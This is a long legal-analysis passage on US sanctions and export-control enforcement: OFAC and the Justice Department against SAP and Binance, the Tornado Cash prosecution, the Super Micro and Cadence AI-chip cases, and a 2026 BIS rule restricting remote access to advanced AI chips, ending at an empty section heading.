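SAP's ignored warnings probably raised its civil penalty. SAP settled with OFAC for 62 percent more than its base penalty of $1,316,157, while Microsoft settled for half of its base penalty. Both companies had reported their violations, and OFAC called both reckless, but only SAP had left audit findings and whistleblower complaints unaddressed for years.

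OFAC and the Justice Department also counted violations differently. OFAC's 190 apparent violations, from June 2013 to January 2018, were 13 sales of licenses, 169 sales of maintenance and updates, and eight sales of cloud subscriptions. It did not count each download or cloud user. If OFAC counted rented computing power the same way, a provider would face one violation per contract rather than one per session.

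### Binance's matching engine

Binance, a company registered in the Cayman Islands, ran the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Its users placed orders to buy or sell, and a program called a matching engine paired the orders solely by price and time. Users could not choose the other party to a trade. When the engine paired an American with an Iranian, the American supplied a service to Iran, which the sanctions prohibit.

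OFAC (2023) counted 1,667,153 trades on Binance, worth about $706 million, that violated sanctions on Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea and parts of Ukraine between August 2017 and October 2022. OFAC noted in the settlement agreement that Binance's matching engine had no controls to stop Americans from trading with barred users.

In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to three charges, including one under IEEPA. Binance was a foreign company and its American users were the ones exporting services, so prosecutors charged it with causing their violations. The U.S. Attorney's Office (2023) quoted the charge in a court filing as "knowingly and willfully causing" the export of services from the United States to Iran. The charge also cited section 2 of title 18, under which someone who willfully causes another person to commit a prohibited act can be punished as if he had done it himself. The other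 person may be innocent, as most of Binance's American users presumably were.

### Proving intent when a program makes the trade

No one at Binance chose to pair any particular American with any particular Iranian. Prosecutors therefore looked for intent in an earlier decision, which was to keep both groups on the exchange and let the engine run without a filter. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, the company knew that the engine "would necessarily cause" illegal trades. This argument requires proof of several facts, and OFAC's account of the internal messages has evidence for each:

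| What Binance had to know | Evidence from internal messages |
|---|---|
| Iranians were using the exchange | In September 2018 the chief compliance officer wrote that Binance had Iranian customers and that the chief executive "knows also. And allows it" |
| Americans were using it too | In February 2020 the compliance officer wrote that Binance tried to get American users to hide their location or supply foreign documents |
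| The engine would pair the two groups | In October 2019 he wrote that a "clean block" of Americans would cut the OFAC risk to a minimum |
| Such trades were illegal | In June 2019 the chief executive told a senior employee that US law required keeping Americans and terrorists from transacting |

The October 2019 message may be the most useful to a prosecutor. The compliance officer thought removing Americans would solve the sanctions problem, so he must have understood that the problem came from having Americans and sanctioned users on the same exchange.

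Other messages suggest that the company's sanctions policy was largely for show. The deputy head of compliance wrote that the chief executive "keeps saying that compliance is here to make Binance APPEAR compliant". In June 2018 the compliance officer misleadingly assured a financial institution that Binance blocked connections from sanctioned countries. This evidence is hard to reconcile with an honest belief that the trades were lawful, so it also helps to meet the *Bryan* standard.

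Criminal law commonly treats a person as knowing that something will happen if he is practically certain that it will. On that view, prosecutors do not need a message about each trade to prove knowledge. But a cloud company with a million customers can be almost certain that a few of them are fronts for barred parties. If that certainty were enough for willfulness, every large provider would be committing a crime by staying in business.

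Binance had more specific knowledge, because it had collected identity documents, phone numbers and IP addresses that placed particular users in Iran and other sanctioned places. It had policies against serving them, but in 2019 an engineer repeatedly warned a manager that they were still using the exchange. The company could have closed those accounts and kept the rest of its business. A court could limit criminal liability to cases like this one by requiring proof that the company had identified barred users, or deliberately avoided identifying them, and continued to serve them. Binance pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide whether to set that limit.

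The civil and criminal cases also cover different periods. OFAC counts violations from August 2017, a year before the earliest internal message it quotes. That gap did not matter for a civil penalty, because civil liability is strict. The illegal trades in the criminal case ran from January 2018 to May 2022, and at a trial prosecutors would have needed other evidence of willfulness for the first few months.

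### What Binance paid

Binance agreed to pay the Justice Department $4,316,126,163 in forfeiture and fines, though this covered failures to prevent money laundering as well as the sanctions violations. It settled with OFAC for $968,618,825, and OFAC counted payments to the Justice Department toward all but $70 million of that.

OFAC calculated a statutory maximum of about $592 billion for Binance because it counted every trade as a violation. The average trade was worth about $424, but the maximum penalty averaged about $355,000 per trade. OFAC settled for less than 0.2 percent of the statutory maximum. In the SAP case, it had counted sales instead, so compute providers cannot be sure which method it would use for them. A long lease to one customer resembles SAP's subscriptions, while a marketplace that sells processor time by the minute is more like Binance.

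OFAC estimated that Binance's operating income from the barred trades was only in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Yet OFAC credited it with paying the Justice Department $898,618,825 for the Iran violations, and prosecutors valued the trades between Americans and Iranians at just over $898 million. The payment appears to reflect the full value of the trades, not Binance's fees. (OFAC's total of $706 million is smaller even though it covers more countries, so the agencies presumably valued the trades differently.) A company that matches data centers with customers for a small commission could likewise face a penalty based on the full value of the transactions.

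Nobody went to prison under IEEPA in the Binance case, the largest of these. Changpeng Zhao, the company's founder and chief executive, pleaded guilty only to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program. The Justice Department called the illegal trades a "clear and foreseeable result" of that failure, but foreseeability is well short of willfulness. A judge sentenced Zhao to four months in prison in 2024, and President Donald Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

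### Roman Storm and Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixing service on the Ethereum blockchain. Users deposit cryptocurrency in a shared pool and later withdraw it to a different address, which makes it hard for outsiders to link the deposit to the withdrawal. Much of the service consists of smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain. Some of them are immutable, meaning nobody, not even the people who wrote them, can change them or switch them off.

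Some Tornado Cash users had lawful reasons for wanting privacy. Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* mentions one who used it to keep his pay private and another who raised money for Ukraine. Thieves also used it, and prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of the founders, with three conspiracies: to launder money, to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and to violate IEEPA. Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement* (2024) summarizes the accusation as allowing criminals, including North Korean hackers, to launder more than $1 billion.

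Prosecutors say the founders knew by the spring of 2022 that the hackers were using the service. They also say the founders changed it so they could announce they were complying with sanctions, but agreed in private messages that the change would not work. If true, this resembles Binance's sham policy and would be strong evidence that Storm knew the law applied to him.

Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to dismiss the case before trial, and she refused in an oral ruling on September 26, 2024. Gibson Dunn's *Digital Assets Recent Updates* (2024) reports that she rejected his arguments on every count and said she could not simply accept his "narrative" at that stage. A judge who considers such a motion takes the indictment's allegations as true and asks whether they describe a crime. Prosecutors therefore still had to prove to a jury that Storm had acted willfully.

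Failla did decide some questions of law against Storm. He had relied on IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which Ali Amirnazmi also invoked for his chemical software. According to Coin Center, which had filed a brief supporting Storm, she applied OFAC's regulations, which narrow the exemption, instead of the statute's broader words. For the money-transmitting charge, she relied on the statute and set the regulations aside, and Coin Center complained that each choice was the worse one for Storm. The criticism has some merit, particularly since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Failla also rejected a free speech defense, reasoning that prosecutors were targeting what the code did and not any ideas it expressed.

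Storm's main defense at trial, as Stocktwits' *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* summarizes it, was that he had only written open-source code and did not control how other people used it afterward. This is a stronger argument than any Binance could have made, because Binance held its users' money, kept its own ledger of their trades and could close their accounts, while nobody could close an account with an immutable smart contract. But Storm had also helped to maintain the service, and prosecutors could point out that the founders controlled the website through which many people reached it.

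The jury convicted Storm in August 2025 of the money-transmitting conspiracy but could not agree on the other two charges. For the sanctions charge, the verdict form filed with the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) gave jurors only the options of guilty or not guilty of "Conspiracy to Violate the IEEPA". It had no separate questions about his knowledge, his control of the service or the existence of an agreement. The deadlock therefore does not show whether jurors doubted that he knew the conduct was illegal or disagreed about something else.

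Storm has asked Failla to acquit him on all charges. According to the DeFi Education Fund, he argues in his motion that failing to prevent a bad act is different from agreeing to assist it. This matters especially for a conspiracy charge, because prosecutors have to prove an agreement. Someone can know that criminals use his software, and even that serving them is illegal, without agreeing with anyone to help them. At a hearing in April 2026, prosecutors replied that Storm had profited from money laundering (yyctrader, *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*).

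Storm's lawyers have also pointed Failla to *Cox v. Sony*, the Supreme Court's ruling on internet providers and piracy. It was a civil copyright case, but it might help Storm argue that a jury should not infer an agreement from knowledge alone.

Storm got some help in November 2024, when the Fifth Circuit held that immutable smart contracts are not "property" that OFAC can block, as Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* explains. OFAC lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025. The charge against Storm survived because it concerns services to the North Korean hackers, who remained under sanctions.

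As of late August 2026, Failla had not ruled on the motion. Prosecutors had wanted to retry the two undecided charges in October 2026, but she set the retrial for April 26, 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm faces up to 40 years in prison if a jury convicts him of both.

### What separated a fine from a charge

Prosecutors can bring criminal charges only for willful violations, but these cases suggest that they do not charge every willful violation. Some of Microsoft's Russian employees apparently knew that they were evading sanctions controls, and SAP accepted that it had acted willfully. Both companies had reported themselves, and neither faced a criminal charge. Binance had not reported itself, and its chief executive knew about the Iranian users, whereas the knowledge at SAP was mainly among regional managers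 and at Microsoft among local staff. There are too few cases to tell whether Binance would have avoided prosecution if it had come forward. Storm, as an individual, could not have counted on a disclosure policy written for companies.

A compute provider that sells through resellers could easily end up in Microsoft's position. It may not know the final customer, and its records may contain clues that nobody has put together. But training a large AI model takes thousands of processors for weeks or months, and an order of that size is much harder to overlook than the software transactions in Microsoft's case, which averaged about $9,000. A provider that asked no questions about such an order would have a weaker excuse than Microsoft did.

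SAP's case is most relevant to how providers use their own records. Cloud companies log where their users connect from, and under the Iran rules those logs can give them reason to know that a service is going to Iran. Blocking users by location, which SAP neglected to do, would work less well against a barred AI developer. The developer's engineers can connect from a third country or hide their location, and a listed company may operate in a country that is not under embargo. The provider would have to check who owns and pays for the account.

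Whether the Binance theory fits depends on how the provider sells. In a self-service cloud, software assigns processors to anyone with a working account, much as Binance's matching engine paired orders. Prosecutors would have to show that managers knew barred customers were among the users and chose to let them stay. For a $40 million lease, a salesperson negotiates the terms and an executive usually approves them, so prosecutors can ask what those people knew about that customer.

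Storm's defense would do little for an ordinary cloud company, which owns or leases its machines and can cut a customer off in minutes. If the company keeps serving a customer after learning that the customer is barred, it does so by choice. The defense would suit a programmer who publishes free software that lets strangers pool their own processors to train a model, and who cannot exclude anyone.

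## Prosecutions over AI servers and chip design software: Super Micro and Cadence

Prosecutors usually charge the smuggling of AI chips and servers under ECRA, because the goods need an export license from BIS. ECRA, like IEEPA, allows prison only for willful violations, so these cases show how a prosecutor might prove willfulness at a company that rents out computing power. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors charged three individuals but not the company, which makes servers. Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed to plead guilty itself.

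### Servers for a company in Southeast Asia

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI processors. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of an unnamed company in Southeast Asia to order servers, supposedly for its own use. The company allegedly had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China without the required license. Prosecutors say it bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in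 a few weeks of April and May 2025.

Each man faced three conspiracy charges in March. Conspiring to violate ECRA carries up to 20 years in prison, and conspiring to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States carry up to five years each. On the ECRA charge, prosecutors must show that each defendant knew the servers were going to China and knew that this was unlawful. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) goes through the indictment's allegations, and later reports add some details:

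| Defendant | Alleged acts that suggest he knew the exports were unlawful | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Got the manufacturer's compliance holds lifted; urged the buyer to hurry before new export rules began | Pleaded not guilty |
| Chang | Got compliance holds lifted; arranged a "friendly" auditor; helped produce false data center leases | At large in Taiwan |
| Sun | Staged dummy servers; moved serial-number labels with a hair dryer; lied to a Commerce Department officer | Pleaded guilty |

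The false papers are probably the strongest evidence. The obvious purpose of a lease that exaggerates a customer's data center space is to persuade someone that the servers are staying there. Whoever arranged it presumably knew the true destination and expected the truth to stop the sale. The compliance staff were checking for violations of export law, so deceiving them was probably not just a way around company policy. Sun's alleged lies to a federal inspector are even harder to explain innocently.

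Liaw's message about the new rules is weaker evidence. In January 2025 the government announced restrictions on AI exports that were to begin on May 13. Fortune (2026) reports that Liaw texted his contact at the buyer, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The message suggests that he kept track of the export rules, but a seller may lawfully hurry to complete sales before a restriction takes effect.

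Some of the evidence also dates from months after the $510 million in shipments. HotHardware mentions reports that Liaw reacted with sobbing emojis to news in late 2025 that authorities had arrested chip smugglers. If he did, he probably saw the resemblance to his own business. The audits with dummy servers took place in August and December 2025. A jury would have to infer from this later conduct what the defendants knew in the spring.

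### Sun's guilty plea

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four counts: conspiring to violate the export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The plea establishes Sun's guilt on those charges, but not every detail in the indictment, and a jury is not allowed to treat it as proof against anyone else. Constantin (2026) notes in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges.

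Sun's testimony could still hurt Liaw considerably. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Sun's plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Someone who took part in the conversations can give a jury direct evidence of what the others said about the law, which false papers don't provide. Liaw's lawyers would presumably answer that Sun is hoping for a shorter sentence. Liaw is due in court on May 3, 2027, and the judge is to sentence Sun on September 8 that year.

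The Commerce Department has since made such cases easier to prove. According to EconoTimes, the department said on November 16, 2026 that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licenses unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. Once that requirement applies, an unlicensed sale to a Malaysian company is a violation even if the servers never leave Malaysia. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the seller knew the sale was unlawful, but not what he knew about China.

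### Other server cases

On October 1, 2026, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley. The Department of Justice alleges in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to get servers to China. One of the three counts is conspiracy to violate ECRA.

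Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to court documents described by the Department of Justice, Hsu and others knowingly exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors.

Prosecutors sometimes point to when a business was founded. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) describes charges against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who founded ALX Solutions shortly after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips they allegedly exported. The timing may suggest that they set out to profit from the restriction, but on its own it is weak evidence that they knew their sales required a license.

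### Cadence's customer in Changsha

Cadence Design Systems, based in San Jose, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 BIS put a Chinese military university, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods and technology. BIS believed the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

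Cadence kept selling to a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC). Cadence's database listed CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist, but NUDT's campus in Changsha included 54 Deya Road. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence admitted that CSCC was an alias for NUDT and that it had made at least 56 unlawful exports worth about $45.3 million. It agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy. The charge cites both ECRA and IEEPA because the conduct began before Congress passed ECRA in August 2018 and continued afterward. The agreement lists one set of elements for both statutes, including that the defendant "acted knowingly and willfully".

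The agreement contains unusually direct evidence that employees knew the law. On the day BIS listed NUDT, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to NUDT would need a license. In May 2015, the head of sales in China told his staff to call the customer CSCC in English and to use NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016, a sales executive let an NUDT professor choose between continuing under the CSCC name and using another.

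Cadence ended its business with CSCC in September 2020, after its compliance staff noticed the university email addresses and the hardware installed on campus. It then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that shared personnel with CSCC. Phytium was a separate company that BIS had not yet listed, and it gave Cadence written assurances about who would use the products. But Cadence knew by then that it had exported the products illegally, and the EAR forbid transferring an item known to have been exported illegally.

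### The same exports in the civil and criminal cases

BIS brought a civil case alongside the criminal one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* describes 61 violations, and its charges require less proof of what Cadence knew:

| Conduct | Civil charges | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| 56 exports to CSCC, 2015–2020 | Reason to know that the customer was NUDT | Knowing and willful |
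| Transfers to Phytium, 2020–2021 (one completed, one attempted) | Reason to know of the earlier violations | Knowledge of the earlier violations |
| Software downloads by Huawei and two other listed companies, 2016–2021 | No mental state alleged | Not part of the plea |

The downloads most closely resemble what might happen at a cloud company. Cadence had procedures for cutting off customers when BIS listed them, but gaps in its systems let three listed customers keep downloading software. Cadence owed a civil penalty for the downloads, even though most were useless without license keys, which it did not supply.

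The word "knowingly" can be misleading in these cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had "knowingly" transferred the technology, but charged in its order that Cadence had "reason to know". The EAR's broad definition of knowledge covers both, and requires much less than willfulness.

Cadence's penalties add up as follows:

| | Amount announced | Amount after credits |
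|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $72.5 million | $47.7 million |
| Forfeiture | $45.3 million | $45.3 million |
| Civil penalty | $95.3 million | $47.7 million |
| Total | $213.1 million | $140.6 million |

The criminal fine was 80 percent of the maximum, and the maximum was twice the gross gain. The two sides counted everything Cadence had received from CSCC as gain, without deducting costs, and added the market value of hardware it had only lent. By that method, the maximum fine for the $40 million lease would be $80 million, not $24 million, and free computing credits could also count as gain. But Cadence agreed to the calculation, so no court had to decide whether it was right.

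### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

To find that a company acted willfully, a court has to find willfulness in the people who work for it. The rule that could have made Microsoft liable for the actions of its Russian employees goes back to *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's criminal liability for illegal rebates its employees had paid to a shipper.

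Instructions to obey the law do not necessarily protect a company. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Oregon threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not pay into a local tourism fund. His manager had told him not to take part in the boycott, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's antitrust conviction. A company can escape conviction if its employees were not acting at least partly for its benefit. The Fifth Circuit reversed the conviction of Standard Oil of Texas in 1962 because the guilty employees had been serving an outsider who bribed them.

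Cadence's case fits the ordinary rule because prosecutors did not need to combine what different people knew. According to the plea agreement, Employee-2, a regional sales director, gave a presentation in March 2016 explaining that the United States had "embargoed" NUDT, and she also dealt with people from NUDT on the CSCC account. Employee-1, who managed that account, attended the presentation and discussed the CSCC name with the professor. Each of them therefore knew both that sales to NUDT needed a license and that CSCC was NUDT.

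Those employees worked for Cadence's Chinese subsidiary. Owning a subsidiary does not normally make a parent company liable for the subsidiary's crimes, but Cadence accepted that the subsidiary had acted on its behalf. A cloud company that sells through a foreign subsidiary might dispute at trial that the subsidiary acted on its behalf.

Some Cadence employees had concealed the truth from its compliance staff. Liang (2026), in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, likewise calls Super Micro a victim of schemes that deceived its compliance team. If the allegations against Liaw are true, this deception would not by itself rule out a charge against the company, because he was a senior executive and prosecutors say he acted to increase its sales. But prosecutors can choose whom to charge, and they may treat a deceived company differently from one whose headquarters ignored warnings. Patel (2026),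 in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, writes that Super Micro has received a grand jury subpoena, which a company can receive simply because it holds relevant records.

### Adding up what different employees know

Prosecutors have a harder task when no single employee knows enough to be guilty. The best-known decision on this problem is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash 31 times, each time by handing a teller several checks for smaller amounts. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, but it reported none of these.

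The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. If one employee knew part of the reporting rule and another knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The First Circuit approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide their work into small parts and should not escape liability because this also divides their knowledge.

The ruling is limited because the jury had to find willfulness as well as knowledge, and the judge did not tell jurors to find willfulness by combining different employees' states of mind. They could find it if an individual employee had willfully failed to file the reports, or if the bank as an organization had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. In a 1997 article, the lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued that later courts had misread the case, which they thought was about willful blindness.

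The D.C. Circuit was also skeptical in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money. A contractor had certified that it had no conflicts of interest, and the jury instructions allowed jurors to combine what its employees separately knew. The court rejected that approach because it could make a company liable for fraud when none of its employees knew a claim was false.

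This objection is even stronger under IEEPA and ECRA. Suppose an account manager at a cloud company knows that a customer belongs to a certain Chinese group but has never heard of the sanctions on it. A compliance officer knows about the sanctions but not about the customer. Together they have all the facts, but neither thinks anyone is breaking the law. Their combined knowledge might justify a civil finding that the company had reason to know, but no one acted willfully. That could change if managers had kept the two employees apart to avoid learning the truth.

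Much of the information a cloud company holds is in logs that no employee has read. Cadence's support records and download accounts contained NUDT and Phytium email addresses for years. Even the theory in *Bank of New England* attributes to a company only what its employees know, so prosecutors would have trouble treating an unread log as knowledge. A regulator could more easily use the log to show what the company should have noticed.

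### A provider that failed to ask

Cadence's finance staff were more like a provider that merely fails to ask about its customer than its sales staff were. In April 2020 a credit manager wrote that there was "literally nothing" about CSCC online in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. A vice president suggested relying on the customer's payment history instead, and Cadence exported another $15.6 million of products to CSCC. In its civil order, BIS treats this episode as a warning that should have led to further checks. The statement of facts in the criminal case focuses on the sales staff, who knew who the customer was.

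The finance staff may have been careless or even reckless, but they were trying to decide whether CSCC would pay its bills. Nothing in the exchange shows that they suspected a violation. A prosecutor would need more evidence, such as a message telling colleagues to stop looking.

A supplier that asks who the end user is can sometimes prevent the violation. According to the Department of Justice, a man named English, one of three people it has charged with conspiring to smuggle AI technology, ordered servers in October 2023. The chip manufacturer tried and failed to verify the supposed end user in Thailand, and the purchase was never completed. When English tried again through another Thai company, he signed a certificate naming that company as the end user. If he knew this was false, the seller's demand for a certificate produced signed evidence against him.

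A provider that asks customers no questions therefore makes both their guilt and its own harder to prove, because the customers never have to lie in writing and its staff have no suspicious answers to ignore. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by requiring providers to verify large customers. A prosecutor could then charge a manager who knew of that duty and deliberately skipped the check, without proving that the manager knew who the customer was.

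## The 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

BIS has long controlled exports of chips and servers, but for years it did not treat renting them out as an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the EAR did not cover the supply of computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed that position in 2014. The EAR cover goods, software and technology. A customer who logs in to a remote server receives the results of a computation but no hardware, and often no software or technology. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best processors could therefore generally rent them in Malaysia.

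A lease could still break the rules if the customer was working on weapons. In 2025 BIS published guidance that applied the EAR's existing "catch-all" controls to cloud access to advanced chips for training AI models. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that BIS warned of military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The controls require a license for almost any item if the exporter knows it is going to such a use, and they also restrict the help that Americans may give. An ordinary lease to a Chinese company that makes chatbots apparently remained lawful.

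In January 2024, BIS had proposed a different rule, based on IEEPA. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Because of its basis in IEEPA, a provider that skipped the checks would have faced civil penalties under section 1705, and criminal penalties if the violation was willful. The Biden administration never finalized the rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reports on AI training but left in place his own 2021 order calling for the identity checks.

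### How section 744.24 works

On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, effective three days later, that narrows its earlier position on cloud computing. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is now the government's term for AI, under an executive order.) Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on ECRA to skip the public comment period that usually comes before a rule takes effect. The public may comment until January 19, 2027, so BIS could still change the details.

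The main provision for compute providers is section 744.24 of the EAR, which regulates the chips rather than the rental contract. A company needs a license to export chips, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that a data center will use them to supply a large amount of computing power to certain customers. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user. An operator in Malaysia can therefore make an in-country transfer of its chips without moving them, by starting to serve a Chinese customer.

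According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the controlled items include advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. A US-origin chip remains controlled when it is put into a foreign-made server. The EAR normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content, but companies cannot use that exemption when they know of a use that section 744.24 prohibits.

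The customers covered are companies with headquarters in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company also counts, because its ultimate parent is in China. The rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so the data center can be elsewhere, such as in Malaysia, Brazil or Norway. Johnson instead describes the rule as covering data centers located in embargoed countries.

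Section 744.24 probably does not require a license for remote access to chips in a US data center. BIS refers to data centers "wherever located", but the license requirement applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer covers only foreign countries. An American company that buys chips in the United States, keeps them there and rents them to a Chinese developer does none of these things.

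### Twelve million units of processing performance

The control applies only above 12,000,000 units of aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989 × 16 is about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, about an earlier rule, gives a figure that matches: it equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, or 15,800 each. The threshold in chips is then:

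12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759.5

A data center crosses it with the 760th H100. Nvidia's faster B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of those are enough.

If H100s rent for two dollars an hour each, a three-year, $40 million lease pays for 761 of them, just over the threshold. Such an order would be routine for a large cloud company, and its sales staff might not realize they had reached a legal limit.

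The threshold appears to measure how much computing power a customer can reach at once, regardless of how long the access lasts. At 40 percent of their top speed, 759 H100s could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, just below the 10²⁵ at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk. A Chinese developer willing to wait could thus train a substantial model without its provider needing a license under section 744.24.

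An operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing a customer's chips between buildings, because the control also covers "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers, and the providers might not know about one another. This would be risky for the customer, since ECRA prohibits any transaction intended to evade the controls.

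The rule is less clear about how to count several customers in one data center. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s. None of them comes near the threshold alone, but together they use 15,800,000 TPP. BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up computing power to be key issues for public comment. If the final wording stays ambiguous, a provider charged with a crime could ask for lenity, as Banki did over family remittances.

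### Later changes and existing customers

A data center operator that acquires chips lawfully may need a new license if it later changes their use. Suppose an operator in Malaysia buys 2,000 H100s in January with the required license, intending to serve local banks, and in June leases 800 of them to a company in Shanghai. The seller has not violated section 744.24 if it did not know in January that this would happen. The operator, however, needs a new license in June because it is changing the chips' use. According to Morrison Foerster, the license requirement applies whether or not the person who holds the chips took part in the original sale.

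Data centers that were already supplying covered companies with more than the threshold before the rule's publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The phrase seems to mean that BIS may cut an operator off from new chips, and it does not include fines or prison. An operator that misses the deadline could argue that export restrictions are the only consequence, though other parts of the rule also require a license for a continuing service.

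The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media company shows. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to police because the same processors can recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, does both. A provider may have only the customer's word about which kind of work it is hosting. If the provider learns that a customer has switched to training models, the exemption no longer protects the provider.

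### What a provider has to know

Section 744.24 applies only if the person making the export or transfer has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time. The EAR define knowledge to include positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, as well as "an awareness of a high probability" of it. BIS may infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning the facts.

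This standard requires more than negligence. Someone who never suspected the truth does not have knowledge, even if a more careful person would have worked it out. In 2004 BIS proposed but did not adopt a definition based on what a reasonable person would conclude. The EAR treat "reason to know" as knowledge in this sense, whereas in OFAC's Iran rules the phrase comes close to negligence. A compliance officer who deals with both agencies could easily confuse the two meanings.

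In practice the difference may be small, because BIS can usually prove what someone suspected only by showing what information he had. If a provider's files show a Beijing billing address, a Chinese parent company and engineers who log in from Shanghai, the person who approved the contract will have trouble convincing BIS that he suspected nothing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on whether persons in the covered countries directly or indirectly own or control them. Under BIS's older guidance, an exporter could generally accept what its customer told it unless there was a warning sign or an express requirement in the EAR. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*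 (2026) describes the new duty as a requirement to identify end users.

BIS presents due diligence as "part of complying" with the license requirement, which suggests that careless checking is not a separate violation. On that reading, a provider that makes no inquiries but has only lawful customers has done nothing punishable. If one customer turns out to be Chinese, the missing checks help BIS argue that the provider deliberately avoided finding out, but they do not prove it, because the provider may have skipped them simply to save money.

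Ownership can also be hard to interpret. Suppose a startup has its headquarters in Singapore and no parent company, but two investors in Shanghai own all its shares. Due diligence would reveal the Chinese ownership, but the license requirement depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A manager could honestly conclude that no license is needed, or could knowingly help a Chinese developer set up the same structure on paper while its real management stayed in China.

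### Letters from BIS

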